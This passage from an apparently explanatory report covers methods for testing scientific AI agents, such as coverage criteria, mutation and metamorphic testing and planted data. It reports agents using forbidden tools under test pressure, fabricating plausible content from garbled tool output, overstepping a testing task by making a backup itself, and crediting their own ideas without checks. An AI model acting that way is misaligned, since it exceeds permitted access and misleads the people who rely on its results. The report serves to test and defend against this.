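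Two more cases restore all ten pairs. The first has three dishes per group, one day and ordinary values for every other factor. The second has twelve dishes per group, one day, a shuffled sheet, a weak dish, current identifiers and no real changes. The boundary test with two dishes per group also belongs outside the table, because it would mask every other factor in its row.

### Do agents fail on pairs?

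The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software, where NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that one or two parameters caused most failures and three or more caused progressively fewer. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67 percent of the failures, and combinations of at most two values triggered 93 percent. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. If every failure involves at most *t* factors, then a suite that covers every combination of *t* factors is in a sense as good as testing everything.

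NIST (2016) reported that no known failure had involved more than six parameters, and NIST's *Our Research Program* describes the evidence as thousands of failure reports. However, an older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive". It lists six studies in which the maximum number of parameters involved in a failure ranged from four to six.

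All of this concerns conventional software, and the likely explanation for the pattern gives some reason to doubt that it carries over to agents. Kuhn (2016) counted the variables in each of 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The distribution resembled that of faults in untested programs. If the rule holds because programmers write conditions with few variables, it should also hold for the tools an agent calls and the scripts it writes. But it may not hold for the agent's choice of script, which can depend on anything in the model's context, including the wording of the request, the file names and the output of earlier steps. No "if" statement limits how many of these matter at once. The agent may also write a different script in every run, so a pass in case 5 is evidence about only the script used in that run.

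A laboratory can test how many factors combine to cause its agent's failures. When a case fails, the tester resets one factor at a time to its ordinary level, repeats the runs and notes which changes remove the failure. If most failures depend on one or two factors, pairwise suites are worth using. If many depend on three, the laboratory needs to cover every three-way combination of factor levels, which takes at least 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases for the gene agent. NIST describes suites that cover combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive". For agents, pairwise testing provides a small set of varied cases, but nothing yet justifies describing it that strongly.

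### Covering the agent's structure

The nine cases vary the data but were not designed around the agent, which may have tools that no case requires. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) proposes a way to find such gaps in systems where several agents divide the work. It represents the system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. Lines between them show which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which agents can hand work to which others.

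Every reachable agent and every line becomes an *obligation*, a thing that some test must exercise. This gives four criteria:

1. At least one test reaches every agent.
2. Every agent uses every tool that it is allowed to use.
3. For every forbidden tool, a test produces explicit evidence about the restriction, such as a refusal or a blocked call.
4. Every possible handover between agents takes place.

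For each criterion, coverage is

Cov = (obligations that at least one test has exercised) / (all obligations),

and it equals 1 if there are no obligations. The third criterion is stricter than it looks. If an agent never calls a forbidden tool, that may only mean that no test gave it a reason to, so the absence of a call doesn't count.

Suppose the laboratory splits the gene agent into a planner, an analyst and a writer. All three may read files, and the analyst may also use a statistics program and a database of gene identifiers. None of them may use the literature search, which was installed for other projects, because the contract forbids looking up published results for the drug. The writer must not use the statistics program either. The planner hands over to the analyst, and the analyst to the writer. That makes 3 agents, 5 allowed tools, 4 forbidden tools and 2 handovers, for a total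 of 14 obligations.

If everything goes as planned, the nine cases exercise 10 of the 14. They miss the four forbidden tools because nothing in the nine tables would lead an agent to search the literature. The laboratory needs a case that does, such as one where the drug is famous and the request is for genes that "make biological sense". Varying the data more thoroughly would not have revealed this gap.

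Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the method on ten workflows built with OpenAI's software kit for agents. The workflows included customer service, social media, investment analysis and web research, but no laboratory science. For each obligation, a language model had five attempts to write a user message that produced the intended behaviour without naming the tool or the agent. In one workflow, a general assistant was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first three messages failed because the assistant answered them itself. The fourth, a request to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish, triggered the handover.

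The ten workflows had 403 obligations. The tests exercised 45 of 65 allowed tools and 31 of 41 handovers. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the counts in its tables add up to 403.) Tools one handover from the start were easy to reach. Many misses were two handovers away or involved two agents with similar jobs. In the investment workflow, several "tools" were really handovers that the test program couldn't call as tools. No message could have exercised them, so coverage can be low because the list of tools is wrong.

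For the forbidden tools, the count has the opposite meaning. Tests broke 23 of the 248 restrictions, in six of the ten workflows. In a financial research system, a request for a complete answer with verification led the planner to call the verifier's functions directly, skipping the intended sequence. Each violation found is useful because it comes with a message that triggers it.

The other 225 restrictions are harder to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh recorded only whether the agent attempted the forbidden call, so a restriction without an attempt may have held under pressure or may never have been put under pressure. The count of violations may also be too low. The customer service workflow was scored at 0 violations in 4, but its first agent attempted a lookup it was forbidden to make during a test of another restriction. The coverage formula accepts evidence from any test, so by that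 rule the workflow had one violation.

Each result comes from a single run with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and simulated tools, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs a declared structure. A single agent that writes its own code can reach almost anything through one tool, the command line, so its graph has hardly any lines to cover.

### Five measures of coverage

Even with a single agent, testers can measure coverage from its traces. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework built mainly around statistical verdicts over repeated runs, defines five coverage measures.

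| Measure | Definition | In the gene example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called at least once / tools available | Did any case use the identifier database? |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools seen / estimated number possible | Did the agent ever retry, skip a step or stop? |
| States | 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of distinct situations seen and λ the number expected | Did a case reach the point where a dish is dropped and the model refitted? |
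| Boundaries | Extreme tool inputs tried / extreme tool inputs listed | Did the agent send the database 0 identifiers, or 20,000? |
| Models | Language models tested / models the agent should support | Did the laboratory test both models it plans to use? |

The first measure, tool coverage, is the easiest to satisfy. It records only whether the agent called a tool, not what it sent, so one call with a trivial input counts as much as a hundred varied ones. For example, the gene database silently translates only the first 500 identifiers it receives. A test that sends it a single identifier brings tool coverage to 100 percent but misses the fault. Bhardwaj acknowledges this limitation and relies on boundary coverage to make up for it, which works here only if somebody names "a very long list of identifiers" as an extreme input.

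Decision paths are a different problem because nobody knows how many are possible. Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If the tests produced *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 12 paths, 6 of them seen once and 3 seen twice, the estimate is 12 + 36/6 = 18, and coverage is 12/18, or 67 percent.

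The estimate works only if some runs follow the same path, meaning they take the same actions with the same tools in the same order. Bhardwaj's trials were about 100 to 600 tokens each, short enough that paths could repeat. The biology agents that Shaked and Nagisetty tested could make hundreds of tool calls per task, and at that length probably no two runs match. Then *f*₂ is zero, and the formula divides by zero. A laboratory could describe paths more coarsely, for instance by which of ten stages the agent went through, but the coverage figure would then depend on how coarse the description is.

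Bhardwaj combines the five measures into a geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. This prevents good tool coverage from hiding that nobody tested a boundary. A laboratory that reads the five measures separately sees the same gap and also where to add a case.

*AgentAssay* states as a formal proposition that higher coverage finds more faults, and refers to its experiments section for support. That section reports how much text the models produced, how long they took and what they cost, but it doesn't compare the faults found by suites with high and low coverage. Bhardwaj describes experiments with deliberately introduced faults as still in preparation.

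### Breaking the agent on purpose

*Mutation testing* addresses that question directly. The tester introduces a deliberate fault and checks whether the test suite detects it. In ordinary software, the fault is a small change to the code, such as a "greater than" turned into a "less than". An agent's behaviour depends on more than code, so Bhardwaj defines twelve kinds of change to four components:

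- In the prompt, replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, or delete an instruction.
- Among the tools, remove one, change their order, or make a description misleading.
- Swap the language model for a comparable one or for an older version.
- In the context, cut the material short, add irrelevant documents, or change the order.

Each altered agent is a *mutant*, and testers say that a suite *kills* a mutant if it detects the difference. The mutation score is

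mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an *equivalent* mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original. With 12 mutants, 2 of them equivalent and 7 killed, the score is 7/10.

Suppose the laboratory deletes the instruction to match the counts to the sample sheet by dish name, and the agent starts matching them by order. Four of the nine cases have a shuffled sheet, but only case 5 should reliably kill this mutant, meaning that the agent fails the case. In cases 1 and 9 the right outcome is to decline, which the agent can do without matching anything correctly. In case 2 no gene responds to the drug, so the agent may well return the correct empty list even with mismatched counts. If someone removed case 5 to save money, the suite would still contain three shuffled sheets but could miss the fault they were meant to catch.

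Kills are harder to define for agents, because two runs of the unchanged agent can also differ. Bhardwaj therefore compares many runs of the original with many runs of the mutant. A suite kills the mutant if the verdict on some case changes, if the pass rates differ significantly and by a large enough margin, or if the overall distribution of outputs or traces shifts. The last condition is very easy to meet. In Bhardwaj's trials, one model produced five times as many tokens as another on the same tasks, so a suite could kill a swapped model on length alone, although the new model might be just as good. A laboratory that wants to know whether its tests catch bad gene lists should count only changes in verdict or pass rate.

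Excluding mutants as equivalent can also inflate the score. Nobody can prove in general that two agents behave alike, so Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials on a set of cases show no significant difference. If those cases come from the suite being tested, every mutant that the suite misses looks equivalent and drops out of the calculation, so a poor suite can score 100 percent. The trials need cases from outside the suite, preferably written by someone else.

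The laboratory needs 2,160 runs to test 12 mutants on 9 cases 20 times each. Bhardwaj suggests using only the most informative 30 percent of the mutants. He also suggests stopping each comparison as soon as the result is clear, which he estimates would halve the number of runs. Together, these two measures would leave about 324 runs.

*AgentAssay* reports no mutation scores, so it offers no evidence yet about how well typical suites do. It includes a theorem that a suite with a high score will probably detect real faults, assuming that complicated faults come with simple ones that the mutants resemble. Bhardwaj notes that this assumption is well established for code but that nobody has confirmed it at scale for agents. A surviving mutant is useful even without the theorem, because if the laboratory can delete the instruction about confounded days and every test still passes, either the instruction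 was unnecessary or a test is missing.

### Letting agents write the tests

Designing cases by hand takes expert time, which is one reason evaluations lapse. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the whole testing process. It tests agents that handle email, files and personnel questions through ordinary on-screen interfaces. Separate specialist agents write the test, set up the data, run the agent under test and judge the result.

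Two specialists, the Test Architect and the Test Analyst, share the work of writing test cases. In the main example, the Architect had to test whether an agent can reply to email. It planned to put a message from a colleague named David in the inbox and tell the agent to answer with the "Q3 projections". The Analyst found that the test included no projections. The agent could only fail or invent figures, and either result would have been due to the test, not the agent's ability. The Analyst added a step to create the data. In the gene example, the equivalent mistake would be to ask for genes that respond to the drug without saying which dishes received it.

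The repaired test then found a real fault. The agent sent David the projections but signed the email with the placeholder "[your name]".

Over 99 tests of five agents, SpecOps reported 164 real bugs and raised 15 false alarms. It missed 26 bugs that human reviewers found in the same runs. Scripts that a language model wrote in advance, one for each test, found 13 real bugs in total, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, found none. In one case, AutoGPT was supposed to check whether another program could back up some files, but it got an error message and began to make the backup itself. SpecOps avoided this confusion by giving each specialist one narrow task. A SpecOps test took less than eight minutes and cost about $0.73.

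From these counts, Ahmed and colleagues calculate that SpecOps found 86 percent of the bugs that appeared during the tests. Each test addressed one feature. The researchers compiled the features from the agents' documentation and existing benchmarks but left out those that were hard to test, so the figure does not account for bugs in the omitted features.

Scientific work would be harder to test this way. Anyone can tell whether an email went to David with the right attachment, and the Test Analyst needed only common sense to notice that the projections didn't exist. But a reviewer needs to know why confounding matters to notice that the treatment in a simulated table is confounded with the day. Automatic generation seems most promising for tables with planted changes, because the program that plants the changes can also supply the answer. An expert would still choose the factors, and a program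 could fill in the 144 combinations.

### How many are enough?

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent's tests are adequate. Developers of ordinary software can measure what share of the code their tests have run. Agent developers instead choose unusual cases from experience, sample traces, group similar requests, or set a tolerable failure rate, and their methods vary by project. As a result, some concerns get little attention. The paper cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of tests dealt with concerns such as security, speed or recovery from faults.

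A coverage figure isn't enough on its own, because an agent can exercise an item on the list and still get it wrong. Kahani and Bagherzadeh demonstrated this with their own measure. They made the tools in the customer service workflow return garbled data and checked whether the agent called the right tool, avoided crashing and gave a substantial reply without exposing the raw error. The agent passed every time, but some replies contained plausible content that it had made up from the garbled data. A gene agent that did the same with a broken identifier database would produce the kind of silent failure that the tests are meant to catch. Each test case therefore needs a defined correct outcome as well as a place on the list. The grader must also be able to recognise that outcome, and sometimes it can't.

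People choose what goes on the list, and 100 percent coverage means only that the tests cover every item on it. The table of nine cases covers all three arrangements of the processing days. If the laboratory adds a fourth arrangement to the list, with all but one of the treated dishes on the first day, coverage of the arrangements falls to 75 percent, although neither the agent nor the tests have changed. Because a team can get a high figure by keeping the list short, anyone who reports coverage should publish the list next to the percentage.

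The contract sets some minimum requirements for the test cases. Every condition for declining needs a case in which it is the only obstacle, and every prohibition needs a case that gives the agent a reason to break it. Each number in the contract needs one case above it and one below. With the eleven pairwise cases added, the gene agent needs perhaps thirty cases in all, which is practical even if each case needs several runs.

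Once the agent is in use, its failures are the best evidence of whether the test suite is adequate. When the agent delivers a bad gene list, the laboratory can check whether any existing case has the same combination of conditions. If one does, either the agent passed it by luck or the case can't detect the fault. If none does, the suite was incomplete, and the failure becomes a new case. A laboratory that keeps finding failures its suite doesn't cover has too few kinds of test, even if its coverage figure is high.

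## How can a result be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

The laboratory made the tables for its nine test cases itself, so it knows the right outcome for each. A real experiment is run to find out which genes respond to the drug, so the laboratory doesn't know the answer beforehand.

Testers call this the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with programs whose output is impossible or impractical to check. A rewritten program can be checked against the old one, but scientific discovery usually has no such reference.

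*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. For example, a check that the script finished without an error is complete, because a correct run finishes without one, but it is not sound, because it also accepts every silent failure. Similarly, failing many of the checks that need no known answer is strong evidence of a fault, but passing them is only weak evidence that the result is correct.

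### Relations between outputs

Nobody needs to know the square of 7.318 to know that −7.318 has the same square. If a program returns two different squares, it is wrong. *Metamorphic testing*, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, builds tests from facts like this. The tester takes a source input *x*₁, changes it into a follow-up input *x*₂, and runs the program *f* on both. A metamorphic relation has the form

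R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

For a program that squares numbers, the input relation R_in is *x*₂ = −*x*₁ and the output relation R_out is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁). The test fails if R_in is true and R_out is false. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress that the relation must be a necessary condition, meaning that every correct program meets it. Incorrect programs may meet it too. For example, a program that returns 0 for every number passes the test for squares.

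*Property-based testing* is a related method that checks each output on its own. A program generates many input tables, and every output must have certain properties whatever the data. For the gene agent, p-values must lie between 0 and 1, no gene may appear twice, and correcting for the number of genes tested must never make a p-value smaller. These checks can detect invalid output but not a well-formed list of the wrong genes. Metamorphic relations can sometimes detect that too, because they specify how the output should respond to a known change in the input.

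| Change to the input | What should happen | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the genes | Same list | Exactly, apart from rounding and ties |
| Swap "drug" and "control" on every dish | Same genes, every direction reversed | Exactly, apart from rounding |
| Rename "control" to "untreated" | Same list | Exactly |
| Double all counts for one dish | Nearly the same changes | Approximately, because the programs treat larger counts as more precise |
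| Shuffle the treatment labels at random within each day | Usually an empty list | Statistically |

Reversing the gene order reveals whether the identifier database is silently translating only the first 500 names, because a different 500 genes would then get through. Swapping the labels reveals whether the agent is comparing the two days, because the directions in its list would stay the same when they should reverse.

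Renaming the labels catches a mistake that swapping them misses. DESeq2 and the other two permitted programs run in R, which takes the alphabetically first label as the baseline unless the script sets another. With the labels "control" and "drug", the baseline is the control and the directions are right. If "control" is renamed "untreated", the drug becomes the baseline and every direction is wrong. The script still passes the swap test, because swapping the labels still reverses every direction.

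The tester should shuffle the labels within each day and use only the shuffles in which each group has three dishes that got the drug and three that didn't. There are 20 ways to choose three of a day's six dishes, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible shuffles over the two days, and 164 of them are balanced in this way. Two of the others reproduce the real comparison, one of them with the directions reversed, and another 36 keep much of the drug's effect because five of the six dishes in one group got the drug. Even with balanced shuffles, the 5 percent limit allows a non-empty list in about one shuffle in twenty. Four or more non-empty lists in twenty shuffles would be suspicious, because chance would produce that less than 2 percent of the time if the shuffles were independent. They are only roughly independent, because they all use the same twelve dishes.

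Testers can also mistakenly write a relation that a correct analysis violates, such as one requiring that loosening the cut-off from 5 to 10 percent only add genes. By default, DESeq2 ignores genes with fewer fragments than a limit, which it sets to get the most genes at the chosen cut-off. Loosening the cut-off can change that limit and so remove a gene from a correct list. A tester should therefore try each relation on a trusted script first.

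### When two runs differ anyway

The formula assumes that the agent always returns the same output for the same input. But the contract allows the agent to use DESeq2 in one run and edgeR in the next, and the two may produce different lists from the same table. A violation could therefore come from a fault or from this ordinary variation.

The laboratory can remove the ambiguity by applying the script from one run to both tables. The exact relations must then hold, and one violation is enough to reject the script. However, this does not test how the agent chose the script. If that choice depends on the order of the genes or the wording of the labels, the laboratory can detect this only by running the agent afresh on both tables.

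When each test uses a fresh run, the tester needs to know how often results differ on identical input. If two runs on the same table give different gene lists in 20 percent of pairs, a run on the original table and a run on a reordered one should differ about as often, and only a clearly higher rate points to a fault. The tester can also loosen the relation expected between the results. After swapping the labels, for example, the tester can ignore genes that appear on only one list and require that every gene on both lists has changed direction. Switching to edgeR may add or remove a few genes but should hardly ever change a gene from "up" to "down".

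### How many errors do the relations find?

Most of the evidence on language models comes from short text tasks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on three models in about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 judged that a statement neither followed from a text nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it judged that the statement followed. The relation requires the same judgement both times, so GPT-4 failed the test, and nobody had to supply the correct judgement to show this.

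On average, 18 percent of the tests failed. The three researchers inspected more than 900 of these failures by hand (the paper gives both 937 and 967) and judged 62 percent to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little, as when a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

The relations also missed most of the errors. The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could check the model's answers to the source inputs. These answers were wrong in about 37 percent of the tests, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those cases. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been acceptable alternatives to the official ones. But on the task with only three possible answers, where comparison is easiest, the relations missed an even larger share, about four-fifths. A model that gets a text wrong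 will often give the same wrong answer for a paraphrase, so the relation holds despite the error.

Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern because 62 percent of the failing pairs failed in at least six of ten runs, but their other figures give some reason for doubt. One relation left the input unchanged and required the same output, and it failed in 10 percent of about 11,200 pairs. Relations that changed capitalisation or tense also failed in 10 percent, so those failures may be just random variation.

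The models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered single questions, so these rates don't predict how a current agent would do on a gene table. False alarms should be less common, because a program can swap labels and compare gene names without ambiguity. Misses are likely to remain, since a wrong method is often wrong in the same way on two related tables. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists relations for agents as future work.

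Programmers have used metamorphic relations on conventional scientific software for longer. *Metamorphic Testing for Quality Assurance of Protein Function Prediction Tools* (2019) cites earlier work on epidemic models. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) describes relations for a program that optimises oil pipelines, some based on physical limits such as the maximum pressure in each segment.

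*Composite metamorphic relations for integration testing* (2023) combines relations for the components of a mutation-detection pipeline into relations for the whole pipeline. For example, if shuffling the sequencing reads leaves the count for each gene unchanged, and unchanged counts give an unchanged gene list, then shuffling the reads must leave the list unchanged. A tester can therefore check a long workflow end to end and test the individual steps only if that check fails.

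### Data with a known answer

A tester can also construct data whose right answer is known. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe how physicists use simulations to test an entire analysis under precisely known conditions. They warn that if the simulation misrepresents the detector or the physics, the error can pass through the analysis and lead to a false discovery.

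Simulated gene tables have the same weakness. The usual method draws counts from the negative binomial distribution, which DESeq2 also assumes. DESeq2 will therefore probably look better on simulated tables than on data from real cells, where genes vary together and one dish may give unusual counts.

Planting changes in real data preserves these complications. Suppose the laboratory has twelve untreated dishes from an old experiment, six from each of two days. It picks three from each day at random and labels them as treated. No dish got the drug, so every gene the agent reports is a false positive. This is a *negative control*, a test where the right result is to find nothing.

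To add real changes, the tester can make 200 genes twice as active in the "treated" dishes as in the "untreated" ones by discarding each fragment of those genes in the untreated dishes with a probability of one half. This keeps the noise realistic. Doubling the treated counts would be worse because they would all be even numbers, and an agent could find the planted genes without any statistics. The grader then counts how many of the 200 genes the agent found and how many others it called significant, using the agent's full table of tested genes because its list stops at twenty.

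Planted signals have left traces in the data. Li and colleagues report that the standard workflow for inserting mutations into sequencing data remaps every edited read to the genome, which leaves a detectable artefact in the mapping quality. A program could find the mutations by recognising this artefact instead of the changes in sequence. HelixForge skips the remapping, and its developers say the artefact nearly disappeared.

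*Blinding* removes one cause of wrong answers, the bias towards published findings and expected results that Bertran and colleagues observed. If the tester replaces the drug name, gene names and treatment labels with codes until the analysis is final, the gene agent can't favour the genes it expects, though it can still favour analyses that produce a long list. In a stricter version, the agent gets ten tables, nine with shuffled labels, and isn't told which is real. An agent that keeps adjusting its analysis until it finds something will find something in the shuffled tables too.

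### Plausible output from a broken program

Aggregate results can look right even when the program behind them is wrong. This happened when an agent extended bayesm, a package of marketing models, after rewriting it in another programming language. Li and colleagues include the team's own account of two extensions, neither of which was correct at first.

One extension added two methods for drawing samples from a posterior distribution, which describes how probable each value of the model's unknown quantities is, given the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and its self-tuning variant NUTS both use the slope of the distribution to calculate each step. On a simulated model with four coefficients, their estimated means were within 0.1 posterior standard deviations of the existing sampler's, and the project's limit was 0.25. They also passed the convergence diagnostics, which check for signs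 that the sampler has not settled on a stable distribution. A model with eight coefficients gave similar results.

On another kind of model, neither method converged. By one diagnostic, HMC had produced about 3.6 times as many effectively independent samples as it had drawn. The cause was an inverted scale, which made the sampler take small steps for uncertain quantities and large steps for well-determined ones when it should have done the opposite. The earlier models had passed because their quantities were all about equally uncertain, so an overall adjustment of the step size cancelled the mistake. In the new model, one quantity was about nine times as uncertain as the others, and the sampler barely moved along it.

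NUTS also had a defect in how it built its path, which biased a quantity that the comparison of means didn't include. *Simulation-based calibration* exposed it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a "true" value from the model's prior, the distribution it assumes before seeing data.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset to get, say, 99 independent draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value.

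If the sampler is correct, then for a given dataset the true value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution. The count is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, and over many repetitions the counts form a flat histogram. A tilted histogram shows bias, and a U-shaped one shows overconfidence. The histogram for NUTS was tilted. After the repair, it was consistent with a flat one, as were those of the other corrected samplers over 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model.

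The other extension, HART, used decision trees to relate customers' characteristics to their preferences. The agent's version made predictions that had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original HART package. But the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients differed from the original's by more than the limit of 0.25 standard deviations, one of them by 1.2. The original package shrinks each coefficient's tree effects towards zero according to that coefficient's scale. The agent had replaced this rule with one fixed number, and no single number could suit all 14. The correlation was probably high because the coefficients differ greatly from one another, which can hide an error in each of them.

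Simulation-based calibration wouldn't reveal a badly chosen model, because it draws both the true values and the data from the model itself. A flat histogram shows only that the sampler fits the model correctly, so the model could still describe the customers poorly.

The gene agent's p-values allow a similar check. On the negative control, a plain test for any change should give a p-value below 0.05 for about 5 percent of the genes and below 0.5 for about half.

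### Comparing independent implementations

If the laboratory has no trusted reference, it can have two agents write the analysis separately and then compare the lists. If the lists differ, either one is wrong or the contract did not specify a choice that affects the answer, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares in Gao and Xiao's study.

Agreement between the programs is harder to interpret than disagreement, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose each program is wrong on 10 percent of tables. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent. But if 60 percent of each program's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong on at least 6 percent, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the errors where they give the same wrong list.

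In the gene example, the two agents share several possible causes of error. Both may use the same language model and so tend toward the same choices. Using two different models reduces this risk, but both agents still read the same contract, look up genes in the same faulty database, and rely on the same sample sheet. Having one agent use DESeq2 and the other edgeR changes only the statistical program, which is probably the least likely part to be wrong.

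### Experiments designed to refute the claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that scientific agents should look for ways their own claims can fail. An agent that writes software can run each version and discard those that fail, so repeated attempts narrow the options. But an agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset gets no new evidence and just adds more plausible explanations, which only experiments can reliably eliminate.

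To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence that there is no such link. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent found that 10 more units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported no association.

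The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per single unit. Rescaled to 10 units, its confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first, and the effect is tiny on a 0-to-27 scale. But the written conclusions do conflict, and a reader who saw only one would have no way of knowing about the other.

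Fa and Culjak propose that every claim based on existing data should come with the agent's best attempts to refute it. They argue that if an agent can produce an analysis easily, it can produce refutation attempts just as easily. They cite POPPER, a 2025 system that tests several predictions of a hypothesis on existing databases and converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. One common conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 into 5, 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is about 31. If a system accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, it will wrongly accept one with no real effect at most 5 percent of the time, no matter how many valid tests it runs.

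That guarantee covers the statistics but not whether each test is relevant to the claim. Fa and Culjak describe one false positive in which a significant association between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell led to a wrong conclusion about gene regulation.

An agent that runs many checks can also reject a sound claim. If a sound claim has a 5 percent chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. The laboratory should decide beforehand which failures would justify rejecting the claim. The agent that made the claim should not be the only one choosing the checks, because if it overlooked a confounder in the analysis, it may overlook it again when checking the claim. Fa and Culjak offer one small demonstration and no evidence that their standard would reduce false claims.

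Few research agents seem to test their own designs. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its method, dataset and settings at once, then credits its own idea with the improvement without testing whether the idea caused it. One early system, *AIGS* (2024), used a separate agent to try to falsify its claims. That agent looked for the point in the project where performance had changed most, then repeated the experiment several times with and without the supposed cause before deciding whether the claimed principle held.

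*AIGS* could do this because its experiments ran on a computer. The gene agent can reanalyse each day separately or leave out one dish at a time. But if the treated dishes received the drug dissolved in a solvent and the untreated dishes received nothing, reanalysis can't separate the drug's effect from the solvent's. Separating them requires new dishes that get only the solvent. A stricter experiment would use cells that lack the protein the drug is supposed to act on. If the claimed mechanism is right, the response should disappear in those cells. The agent can easily propose both experiments, but someone still has to spend weeks at the bench carrying them out.

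### Which faults each check catches

The table below applies the checks to six possible faults in the gene example. "New experiment" means the laboratory repeats the treatment with solvent-only controls and measures the genes on the agent's list.

| Fault | Reordered genes | Swapped labels | Shuffled labels | Planted changes | Second program | New experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares days, not treatments | no | yes | yes | yes | perhaps | yes |
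| Always reports "up" as "down" | no | no | no | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Doesn't correct for the number of genes tested | no | no | yes | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Database translates only 500 genes | yes | no | no | yes | perhaps | no |
| Someone exchanged two dishes before filling in the sheet | no | no | no | no | no | probably |
| The solvent causes the response | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

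The agent that always reports "up" as "down" passes all three relations in the table because it makes the same mistake on the source table and the follow-up table. Planted changes expose the mistake because the tester knows whether each altered gene should be reported as up or down.

In the last two rows, the analysis is correct and the fault is in the dishes or the sample sheet, so no test of the agent can find it. The new experiment misses only the faulty database, because the twenty genes on the list may all respond to the drug, and the biologist who follows them up won't learn about the responding genes that the database left out.

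## How many runs are needed before an agent passes or fails?

The checks described so far cover a single run, or one script applied to two tables, so they don't measure how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds only 5 percent of the time will still pass one test in twenty on average, so at 95 percent confidence a single success rules out only success rates below 5 percent.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's scores vary. The study ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within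 the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

Averaging hides much of this randomness over 500 tasks but far less over nine test cases. An agent that passes each case 90 percent of the time will pass all nine in only 39 percent of attempts.

### From a criterion to a pass rate

The gene agent's contract defines an acceptable run. To accept the agent itself, the laboratory needs a claim about how often its runs are acceptable, such as "on tables like case 5, the agent meets every criterion in at least 90 percent of runs". The probability that a run meets every criterion is the *pass rate*, which the tester has to infer from a limited number of passes and failures.

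The inference can go wrong in two ways. A *false rejection* turns away an agent that is good enough, and a *false acceptance* lets through one that isn't. Suppose the laboratory considers a pass rate of 90 percent good enough and 80 percent unacceptable, and has no strong preference in between. It tolerates a 5 percent chance of rejecting a 90 percent agent and a 10 percent chance of accepting an 80 percent one. The usual approximation for the number of runs is

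*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 101,

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a normal distribution exceeds 5 and 10 percent of the time. An exact calculation gives about 110 runs, because failures come in whole numbers. The agent passes if it has at most 16 failures.

The number of runs depends mostly on the gap between the two success rates and less on the choice of error rates. Telling 90 percent from 85 takes about 360 runs, while a dozen are enough to tell 90 percent from 50. A false acceptance could waste months of the biologist's work, so she might want to swap the tolerances for false acceptance and false rejection. The approximation then gives 109 runs instead of 101.

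Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs, because both pass rates are estimates with their own error. To detect a drop from 90 to 80 percent with the same error rates, the laboratory needs about 214 runs of each version.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

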